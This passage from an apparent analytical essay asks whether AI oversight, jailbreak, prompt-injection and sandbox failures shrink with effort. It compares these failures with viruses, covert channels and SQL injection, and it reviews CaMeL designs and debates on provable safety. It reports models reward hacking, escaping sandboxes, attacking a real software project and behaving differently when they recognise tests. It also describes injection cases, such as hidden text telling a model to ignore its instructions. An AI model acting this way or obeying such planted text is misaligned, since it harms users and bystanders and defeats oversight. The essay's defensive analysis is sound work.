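These estimates fall further as the gap widens. The gap doesn't measure effort spent on oversight, but a developer can narrow it by using a stronger overseer. In three of the games, greater general ability helped overseers more than it helped their opponents. In Backdoor Code it helped the saboteurs more, because they produced working sabotage more often, not because they got better at hiding it.

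Developers can also add stages, so that a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and so on. Each stage is easier than one big step, but every stage has to succeed. Suppose the general gap is 400 points, each point of general ability is worth one point in the game, and the game favours overseers enough that a single step succeeds half the time. With two stages, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. The chance that every stage succeeds falls to 56% with three stages and 52% with four, so in this example more effort helps only up to the second stage. The estimates in the table already assume the best number of stages.

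The percentages come from fitted lines, not observed failures of real oversight, and the opponents were ordinary models prompted to deceive. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that a model that had learned to deceive in training would be a more realistic opponent. Their results are better evidence about which kinds of oversight improve with ability than about how often any of them would fail.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

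After 900 test prompts without a failure, the 3/n rule shows only that the failure rate is probably below a third of one per cent. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same number of prompts. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a tiny chance of answering it on another try. The paper measures this chance for each prompt and studies how the highest chance grows as the number of prompts increases.

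They find that the logarithm of the highest chance of a harmful answer from any prompt in a sample follows a power law in the number of prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a chance of 10⁻⁸ of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and under the power law it halves again with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is therefore 10⁻² for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest of 100,000. This model would probably show no failures in a test of 1,000 prompts, yet a deployment with 100,000 prompts would include one that produces a harmful answer one time in ten.

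To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of prompts asking for instructions for dangerous substances, fitted the trend to the ten riskiest prompts in a small sample, and compared the forecasts with what happened in a much larger one. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the single riskiest prompt were that close. The method underestimated that risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

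A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true rate of 0.1% or 10%. The method also assumes that real prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. If those assumptions hold, it gives a developer a reason to act before any failure occurs.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt to defeat a safeguard succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1%, that chance is 63% over 1,000 attempts. If the developer cuts p tenfold, to 0.01%, the chance over 1,000 attempts drops to 9.5%, but an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

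Lowering the chance that each attack succeeds forces an attacker to make more attempts, but no chance above zero gives a guarantee against unlimited attempts. An attacker needs about 693 attempts for an even chance of success at 0.1% per attempt, and about 6,931 at 0.01%. Engels and colleagues apply the same formula to a series of oversight decisions in which a single failure would be permanent, and express the result as a half-life.

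The defender can also limit n, the number of tries. If a company closes an account after ten suspicious requests, an attacker with a 0.1% chance per try has about a 1% chance per account, though someone with 100 accounts still gets 1,000 tries. The formula also assumes that tries are independent. Repeating a prompt that never works doesn't improve the attacker's chances, and an attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts.

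AISI measures a related quantity, the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. For biological misuse, AISI found that this time increased 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. But AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

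Experts could defeat the safeguards both before and after the improvement, so the failure rate by that standard stayed at 100%. The 40-fold increase in attack time is still rapid progress if the goal is to make an attack take longer than most attackers will spend. Another 40-fold increase would turn several hours into several working weeks. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and AISI found an increase only for certain models and types of request.

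### False statements in theory and in tests

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli proved that no language model can avoid it entirely. Their argument resembles the halting proof:

1. List all the models under consideration, and list all possible prompts.
2. Define the correct answer to the first prompt as something other than the first model's answer. For the second prompt, choose an answer that neither of the first two models gives, and continue in this way.
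3. The tenth model is then wrong on the tenth prompt and on every later one, and the same holds for each model at its own place in the list.

The proof defines correct answers using a function built to contradict the models, rather than facts about the world. Every model's answers differ from this function's on infinitely many prompts, but the proof doesn't establish how often people would ask those prompts. It also counts "I don't know" as an error, because it allows only one correct answer to each prompt.

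Two replies in 2025 took up these points. Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues proved that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes. Any fixed source of prompts gives almost all its probability to prompts below some length, and there are only finitely many of those. A model that has learned the right answers to prompts making up 99.9% of the probability is wrong at most 0.1% of the time, even if it is wrong on infinitely many others, so the two theorems are compatible. The result doesn't make the required training practical, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words.

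In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and colleagues pointed out that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. For example, a program with a small database of facts and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. However, they also derived a lower bound on the error rate of models trained only to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, such a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

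They blame much of the remaining problem on tests that give no credit for abstaining. A model that is 80% sure of an answer gains by guessing if errors carry no penalty. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses nine, the same guess loses a point on average, so the model does better to abstain.

OpenAI published a comparison with the paper, using short factual questions that are hard for language models. Its older model o4-mini abstained on 1% of them, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Abstaining more often therefore cut the share of false answers by almost two thirds. But if every question without a correct answer counts as a failure, the failure rate rose slightly, from 76% to 78%. When the newer model did answer, it was still wrong more than half the time.

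### The spread between current models

A large difference between models on the same test is evidence against a limit they all share. In December 2026 the safety startup Gray Swan published rates of reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from 25 scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports results from CheatBench, a similar test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety.

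Anthropic tests a different failure, escape from a sandbox, which is an environment meant to restrict what an agent can reach. It deliberately weakens the sandbox and records how often its models use credentials or files from outside it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the test has more than 1,800 scenarios, and a model can solve most of them only by escaping.

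| Test | Lowest rate reported | Highest rate reported | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, reward hacking | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 4.1% |
| CheatBench | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 78% (Grok) | 11% |
| Anthropic, use of resources outside the sandbox | 3.1% (Claude Mythos 5.2) | 39% (Claude Mythos 5) | 3.3% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats in most of Gray Swan's scenarios, but cheating that often is not inevitable for language models. A cheating rate depends on the test as well as the model. Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1% on one cheating test and 11% on the other. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% is therefore not a measure of how often it cheats on real tasks.

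Even a rate that low may be too high. Gray Swan's report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, argues that developers should aim very close to zero because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent with 100 independent opportunities and a 0.8% chance of cheating on each has a 55% chance of cheating at least once. The repeated-attempts formula also applies to prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material a model processes. Gray Swan found that 15 attacks compromised the most resistant model 2.3% of the time and the least resistant 94.3% of the time.

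Anthropic's results come closest to an effort curve because they cover successive versions of one model. The rate fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Chance can't explain a fall that large across 1,800 scenarios. But Anthropic changed many things between versions, so the results don't show which change lowered the rate or whether more of it would lower the rate further.

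### Models that recognise tests

Another possible explanation for the sandbox results is that the newer models are better at noticing tests. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, the more widely available version of the same model, voiced suspicion of being in an evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026, in Chinese) reports that in 96% of runs in a pre-release AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

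Anthropic also examined models' internal activity during its behavioural audits and scored how much awareness of being tested shaped what they did. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that this awareness affected a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

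Believing that it is being tested can make a model behave better or worse. According to Tangermann's *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*, Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved "unusually well" after recognising a test. During an AISI security test in July 2026, however, Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project whose maintainers had nothing to do with the test. In simulated repeats, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that doing so would harm real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation.

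Good behaviour in a recognised test is harder to interpret. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and never leaves the sandbox in those. A measured rate of 3.1% then means that it leaves the sandbox in 31% of the tests it doesn't recognise, which is not far below the 39% for Mythos 5. If recognition makes no difference, the rate is 3.1% in both kinds of test. If the model is more reckless when it thinks a situation isn't real, the rate in real use could be below 3.1%. The falling rates therefore show that developers can change how models behave in these tests, but not how much of that change carries over to real use.

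Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", even though the model's sandbox rate was about half that of Mythos 5. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

To separate the explanations, researchers with white-box access could alter the model's internal activity to weaken its sense of being tested, then rerun the same scenarios. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, mentions that the alignment evaluations of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, used this kind of steering, and argues that outside evaluators need the access to do it too. If the sandbox rate stayed near 3%, recognition of the test would be an unlikely explanation for the fall. A rise towards 30% would suggest that much of the improvement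 depended on recognition, provided that the steering hadn't impaired the model in other ways.

Evaluators also need to know how often the model suspects it is being tested during ordinary work, because Santos-Grueiro's bound depends on how well a model can tell tests from real use. If a model suspected a test in 96% of real tasks as well, that suspicion would give it no basis for behaving differently in the two settings.

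## What happened in deployed systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests, because a misconfiguration had connected supposedly simulated environments to the internet. The connection was an ordinary engineering fault that correct settings would have prevented, however one judges the models' conduct.

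Computer viruses, covert channels and injected instructions were harder to classify. For each, a proof or a strong argument suggested that no defense could fully succeed, but engineers still had to decide what to do about systems that people were already using.

### Virus detection

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Cohen (1984) proved that no program can always tell viruses from harmless programs. Like Turing's halting proof, his proof uses a program that runs the detector on its own text and then does the opposite of what the detector reports. *Cure of Computer Viruses* gives the proof in a few lines of code.

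A virus that contains a detector, and spreads only if that detector reports no virus, is sure to defeat only that detector. In 2000 David Chess and Steve White described a single virus that defeats every detector. Whenever it spreads, it replaces one of its subroutines with random code. Each copy infects further programs only if that subroutine, run on the copy's own text, reports no virus. For any detector, some possible copy contains that detector as its subroutine, and the detector is wrong about that copy.

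Cohen also found three kinds of systems that could resist viruses: those whose users share nothing, those that cannot run general programs, and those that limit both sharing and how far shared information can travel. Only the last seemed practical to him. Most people kept their general-purpose computers and installed virus scanners, whose error rates testers can measure.

For a scanner, a missed virus is a failure of soundness and a false alarm is a failure of completeness. A scanner that blocked every file would miss nothing, so testers have to count both. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) covered 20 products. A forum thread about the results, *AV-Comparatives Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), gives figures for two of them. Microsoft Defender blocked 99% of 400 threats with no false alarms, and ESET Home Essentials blocked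 98.5% with two. The difference between four misses and six is too small to show that one product is better. A product that misses 1% of 400 cases could have a true miss rate from about 0.3% to 2.5%.

A larger test, AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026), used 10,000 recent samples. The results for one product, Panda, reported in the thread *AV-Comparatives Consumer Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026), suggest how much a scanner can depend on up-to-date information. Panda detected 56.1% of the samples offline and 88.2% online. Its overall protection rate was 99.17%, probably because it also stopped some programs after they began acting maliciously. But it raised 54 false alarms. On the scale in AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026), a product with more than 40 false alarms gets the lowest rating, regardless of how many threats it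 stops.

Cohen's theorem is compatible with a scanner that misses half of all viruses and with one that misses one in a billion, so it doesn't explain any of these figures. Scanner makers have treated the miss rate as a tunable parameter, with good results, but they have to keep spending to hold it down. Malware writers can buy the same scanners and revise their code until it passes, so a scanner without updates gets worse over time.

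### Covert channels

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) used that name for the problem of how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that it doesn't leak the data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the program could hide information in the bill for its services, for example in the last digits of the amount. It could also hold a file open or leave it closed at agreed times while its owner tries to open the same file, so that each success or failure conveys one bit. Or it could vary its load on the computer, and another program could detect the change in speed. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, meaning one that was not intended for communication.

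Lampson argued that engineers could in principle find and block every channel, but he doubted that any rigorous method could list them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking a covert channel would take too many resources, he suggested limiting how much information it could carry. In 1975 Steven Lipner similarly concluded, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, that engineers could close the file and billing routes with little overhead, but that closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably.

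The US Department of Defense therefore judged leaks by their rate. Its criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, became a department standard in 1985 and include *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. The guideline classifies a channel's rate as "high" if it exceeds 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals then ran at about that speed. It describes channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, and it recommends that systems be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 0.1 bits per second.

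The protection these rates give depends on the size of the secret. A 256-bit encryption key leaks in under three seconds at 100 bits per second and in just over four minutes at 1 bit per second.

| Secret | At 100 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 0.1 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no fact | 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| 64-bit key | 0.6 seconds | 64 seconds | 11 minutes |
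| 256-bit key | 2.6 seconds | 4 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Satellite image of 512 × 512 pixels, 8 bits each | 5.8 hours | 24 days | 243 days |

*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) notes that no specific policy justifies the Orange Book's limits and that each site needs its own threat analysis. If a system creates 64-bit keys that stay in use for eight hours, even 0.1 bits per second is too fast, and Gligor suggests 0.002. A channel of 10,000 bits per second may be tolerable in a system that processes 10,000 satellite images of farmland. In an hour it leaks fewer than 20 images, or less than 0.2% of the collection, and an audit would very likely catch anyone who used it for that long.

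Engineers could often slow a known channel with little loss of performance. For example, many operating systems numbered programs in the order they started. A sender could signal a 1 by starting a program between two that the receiver started, because the receiver would then see a gap in the numbers. This channel carried between 10 and 500 bits per second in most systems. Assigning the numbers at random can reduce that rate to almost nothing, with a negligible effect on the computer's speed. Another technique, which makes the clock that programs see slightly irregular, slowed one type of computer by 5% to 6%.

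The rate of a known channel is therefore a tunable parameter, but tuning it does nothing about undiscovered channels. A low rate also doesn't guarantee little harm. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that AI agents could use even a tiny channel to send the most damaging fact available, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis, which takes one bit.

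### SQL injection and its cure

Many websites store data in a database that accepts commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a site asks for a customer's name and pastes the answer into a command that looks up that customer's orders. An attacker can type a quotation mark followed by a new command instead of a name, and the database will run the new command. This attack, SQL injection, can expose or alter everything in the database.

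A parameterised query prevents the attack. The programmer writes the command with a blank in it, and the database receives the customer's answer separately. The database treats the answer as a value and doesn't run it, even if it looks like a command. The defence doesn't need to recognise attacks, so there is no failure rate to reduce as long as programmers use it everywhere.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes how long the fix for SQL injection took to spread. Attackers began using the technique in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010. After a decade of break-ins, developers adopted safer defaults, and such flaws are now rare in websites. Someone looking only at the number of attacks in 2010 might have thought the problem was permanent.

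### Why prompt injection has no equivalent cure

David C illustrates prompt injection with a recruiter who asks a language model to score job applications. One applicant adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application.

The model receives the recruiter's request and the application as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts what comes next. Nothing in that process marks one part as a command and another as data. Developers can label the untrusted part or train the model to give the user's words priority. These measures make the model less likely to obey the hidden text, but they don't rule it out the way a parameterised query rules out SQL injection. David C therefore thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. He advises organisations to limit the likelihood of an attack and the damage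 it can do, and to consider not using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

Two weeks later, OpenAI reached a similar judgement in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which compares prompt injection to scams that target people and describes it as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company trained a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas web browser. The attacking model proposes a hidden instruction, receives a simulation of how the agent would reason and act, then revises the instruction and tries again. One email it wrote made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks that had worked.

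Filters that screen incoming text are a weak substitute for separation. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* warns that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks. It describes an attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked half the time in tests with a particular request. Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Milad Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks by adapting their attacks to each one. Even a small success rate matters, because attackers can try repeatedly.

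The NCSC and OpenAI are making engineering judgements about language models that read commands and data in one stream, not proving that a fix is impossible. Even if developers cannot fix the model, they may be able to build a system around it in which obeying a hidden instruction does no harm.

### Separating the plan from the data

In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design that restores much of the separation outside the model:

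1. One language model, the planner, sees the user's request but none of the untrusted material. It writes a short program that lists the steps to take.
2. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program asks for. It has no access to tools such as email.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks every use of a tool against security rules.

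Suppose a user asks the agent to send a summary of some meeting notes to a colleague, and the notes contain an instruction to email them to a stranger. The second model may obey and write a bad summary, but the program has no step that emails a stranger. The rules in the third step cover attacks on the data itself. For example, if the program takes the colleague's address from the notes, an attacker could change it, and a rule could then block the email.

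With this protection, agents complete fewer tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, each shared among several agents. Using CaMeL in every agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five language models. The two strongest models lost 13.4 points. Most of the failures arose because the planner has to commit to a program before it sees any data. A CaMeL agent therefore can't add a step, as an ordinary agent could, when a sensor reading calls for a further check.

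*Can CaMeLs Talk?* also reports a security flaw that appears when agents work together. A user asked a group of three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent fetched the records, which contained a hidden instruction to email them to an outsider. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to the outsider to its program. The group leaked the data even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

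The remedy, multi-CaMeL, resembles a parameterised query. One agent sends instructions and any untrusted data to another separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared the designs on a second set of tasks, with 949 attacks on each of the five models.

| Defence | Average share of attacks that succeeded | Share for GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable model |
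|---|---|---|
| Only the model's own training | 12.9% | 36.1% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Multi-CaMeL lowered success on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL, but that result is weak evidence by itself, because GPT-5.5 also resisted all 949 attacks with no added defence, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed. The argument from multi-CaMeL's design is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how persuasive an attack is.

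That argument depends on the interpreter tracking data correctly, which the current one does not always do. Suppose a program sets a flag to 0 and changes it to 1 only if an email contains a certain word. When the word is missing, the interpreter may still label the 0 as trusted, even though it depends on the email. Multi-CaMeL also lets untrusted data determine which of the planner's prewritten steps run. This is a weaker guarantee than a parameterised query gives, but engineers can repair the faulty tracking without changing the design.

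### Taking tools away after untrusted input

A simpler design lets the agent read anything but removes its dangerous tools when it reads untrusted content. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes information from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, an agent that reads email from strangers would have no tools that a stranger shouldn't control.

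Dongol proves when a rule of this kind prevents leaks. The proofs compare an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and safeguards but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the reference agent. This definition allows useful disclosures. If a calendar assistant shares its owner's free times with anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker gains nothing by obtaining those times through a hidden instruction.

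The main theorem shows that an agent is secure, whatever untrusted text it reads, if a monitor permanently removes every tool a hidden instruction could use, and does so no later than the first time the agent reads such text. The proof checker Isabelle/HOL has confirmed the theorem. The theorem assumes that a trusted program fixes the agent's plan in advance, that each hidden instruction triggers only one action, and that the model's decision to obey doesn't depend on the secrets. The theorem covers only leaks, so an attacker might still make the agent do something harmful that reveals nothing.

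The timing of the restriction matters. If the agent reads an attacker's email and looks up an account number before it loses its ability to send messages, it can still follow the email's hidden instruction. The restriction also makes the agent less useful, because an agent that loses its email tool after reading a message cannot reply to it. Dongol points out that a monitor that refuses every action is secure by this definition, so developers must check separately that the agent still does its job.

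Asking the user to approve each message would let the agent reply, but it can reopen a covert channel. Suppose the user approves the exact wording of a reply, and a hidden instruction makes the agent try to send private data first. The monitor blocks the attempt unless the data matches the approved reply. If it matches, the message goes out one step early, so an attacker who can time messages learns that the data and the reply are the same. This is a tiny leak of the kind Lampson described in 1973.

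All these designs need someone to specify what the agent is supposed to do. *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that defences that constrain an agent's actions don't have to recognise an attack, but they do need a clear statement of the intended actions. That is easy to provide for a request to summarise a document and send it to a named person. If the request is to deal with whatever is in the inbox, the actions depend on the contents of the emails. For such open-ended requests, developers still rely on the model's own resistance to attacks.

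### The NIST proof about guardrails

In June 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can make an AI system safe against every prompt. Guardrails here are the rules and filters that decide which prompts a system blocks. According to NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, there is always a prompt that defeats them, and an attacker only has to find it.

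Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts with the set of all prompts that a policy deems unacceptable and blocks. The set is infinite if prompts can be of any length, because anyone can lengthen a bad prompt by adding harmless words. The rest of the proof adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

Vassilev's proof also has the same weakness as Hasan's. The unprovable truth concerns the length of the programs that print a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without that information. Vassilev nevertheless concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

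The theorem doesn't imply that every guardrail it covers lets some prompt through. It applies even to a guardrail that blocks every prompt, since the set of blocked prompts is infinite and a checker can't establish how complex most of them are. The prompts in the theorem are ones that the policy blocks by definition, so the proof never produces one that gets through.

Vassilev extends the theorem to real systems, which limit the length of prompts. But part of that proof covers the case in which the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt. A checker that does not confirm a false statement is correct, so that case involves no unprovable truth.

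The conclusion may still be right about chatbots that answer open-ended questions. People can express the same request in endless ways, including metaphor, role-play and pictures made of keyboard characters, and Vassilev cites a public competition in which attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded. But this evidence comes from experiments on particular systems, so it doesn't show that every possible guardrail fails, and it has little bearing on systems that accept only a narrow range of requests.

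Even if some successful prompt always exists, a security team also needs to know how hard it is to find and what an attacker would gain from it. The claim is equally true of a system that an amateur can break in a minute and one that would take a team of experts a year. A successful prompt may produce an offensive poem from one system and a company's customer records from another. Vassilev observes that the proof gives attackers no recipe, and that an attack on the old guardrails may fail against updated ones. The stated aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have, and defenders can adjust how much it takes regardless of what the theorem establishes.

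NIST relays Vassilev's advice that organisations should try to find new attacks before others do, update their guardrails whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack gets through. Makers of virus scanners have worked in much the same way for decades. Only the third measure helps against an attack nobody has seen before. For example, if an agent loses its ability to send messages as soon as it opens a stranger's email, a new kind of hidden instruction in that email cannot make it send out the user's tax records.

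## Experts who disagree about guarantees for AI

NIST's advice to keep updating guardrails assumes that nobody can prove an AI system safe against every attack in advance. Some researchers think the same is true of all advanced AI, while others think developers could get such proofs by designing systems to allow them. Both groups mostly accept the same theorems but disagree about which systems people will build and how much harm a wrong verdict would do.

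### Who checks the checker

In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) argues that a proof is only as trustworthy as whatever checks it. The checker needs its own checker, and the chain usually ends with a human, whose reasoning nobody can verify. An AI system can serve as a verifier, so Yampolskiy concludes that it has the same problem and that complete certainty about AI is impossible even in theory.

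This regress, like Gumbau Mezquita's regress of supervisors, can end at a small program that people examine directly. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point to a proof checker with only 300 lines of code. Yampolskiy concedes in his own paper that probabilistic checking should provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for", which describes assurance as a tunable parameter.

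In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) makes the stronger claim that people cannot permanently control a system more intelligent than they are. One argument is that anyone who could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But a safety check doesn't need to predict exact decisions. A weak chess player can't predict a champion program's next move, but can be sure it will be legal if a simple rule-checker blocks illegal ones. It is hard to write an equally clear rule for blocking harmful actions.

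Yampolskiy also places the burden of proof on those who think control is possible, and wants governments to consider limited moratoriums and partial bans. The paper quotes two people who take the danger seriously but don't infer that control is impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks humanity is probably doomed, objects that "impossible" is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, so one working design would refute it. Christiano says that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence of its difficulty unless they produce a proof of impossibility.

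In the 2020 paper, Yampolskiy covers only what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that people can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. He reasons that a solution to the hardest case would also handle easier ones, which is plausible, but a proof that the hardest case is impossible does not show whether the easier ones can be solved.

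The paper also states that there is no such thing as partial safety where human extinction is at stake, yet it concludes that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts. The second claim is easier to defend. A 1% annual chance of catastrophe adds up to about 40% over 50 years, while a 0.1% annual chance adds up to about 5%.

### Großmann's case against a one-time solution

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, published in November 2026, Gerrit Großmann argues that solving one part of the alignment problem doesn't solve the next. People disagree about what AI should do, their values change, and AI may change the values people judge it by. Even with a fixed target, Großmann sees no general guarantee that systems in open-ended use will meet it. And systems that each meet their targets can still cause harm together or through their effects on society.

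One of the paper's examples is software that decides where police should patrol. More patrols in a district record more crime there, so the software sends still more patrols, even if every record is accurate. A verifier that examined only the software's individual predictions would miss this, because the fault is in the loop between the software and the police.

The title overstates the argument. Großmann acknowledges that the theorems behind "not solvable" are worst-case results and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

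Großmann answers the objection that nearly perfect alignment may be good enough by arguing that rare failures add up over millions of uses and can spread from one system to another. If failures only add up, a failure rate ten times lower means a tenth as many failures, but failures that spread can be worse. Suppose each failure causes an average of R more. When R is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average total of 1/(1 − R) failures, which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the number can keep growing. Making the first failure rarer then only delays the problem, so developers would have to limit how systems affect each other.

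Großmann's policy differs from Yampolskiy's. Großmann opposes halting AI development until someone solves alignment, because that may never happen and waiting could delay measures that society already needs. Großmann's recommendations are close to NIST's: monitor AI's effects on society continuously, prepare institutions to respond, and keep the people who deploy AI accountable. Since Großmann also argues that monitors cannot reliably detect harmful behaviour, the policy must rely on limiting damage as well as preventing it. That is reasonable if society can recover from the failures, but Yampolskiy is mainly concerned about a failure that it can't recover from.

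### Systems that carry their own proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro don't propose to verify arbitrary AI systems. Like Melo and colleagues, they want developers to build systems that come with proofs:

1. AI systems learn useful knowledge and methods through ordinary training.
2. People write formal safety requirements, with help from AI.
3. AI turns what it has learned into ordinary program code and proves that the code meets the requirements.
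4. Computers, drones, DNA synthesisers and other powerful machines check the proof and refuse to run code without one.

Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. They expect that the final code will not be a neural network, because the inner workings of networks are too messy to verify easily. They argue that little would be lost, since neural networks' strength is in learning and other kinds of program can run just as efficiently. Their proposal therefore depends on the unproved assumption that AI can translate what a large network has learned into code that a verifier can handle.

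Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, but dividing the search into parts can help. For example, a search for a particular 40-bit string has about 1.1 trillion candidates, but only about 2.1 million if one can find each half separately. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become good at this kind of search.

They also call their approach the only path to controllable AGI. Their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, any safety property without a proof can be violated, and a powerful AI may find a way to do so. But for a finite machine, a list of every possible run counts as a proof, and that list may be too long to write down. A team's failure to find a proof therefore doesn't show that the system has a flaw. If a flaw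 does exist, an attacker may also be unable to find it.

### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches with three components. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the outputs meet the specification according to the world model. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

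In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that these proofs cover the model and not the world. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but this couldn't prove that the rover would land safely. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Removing every software fault would therefore lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

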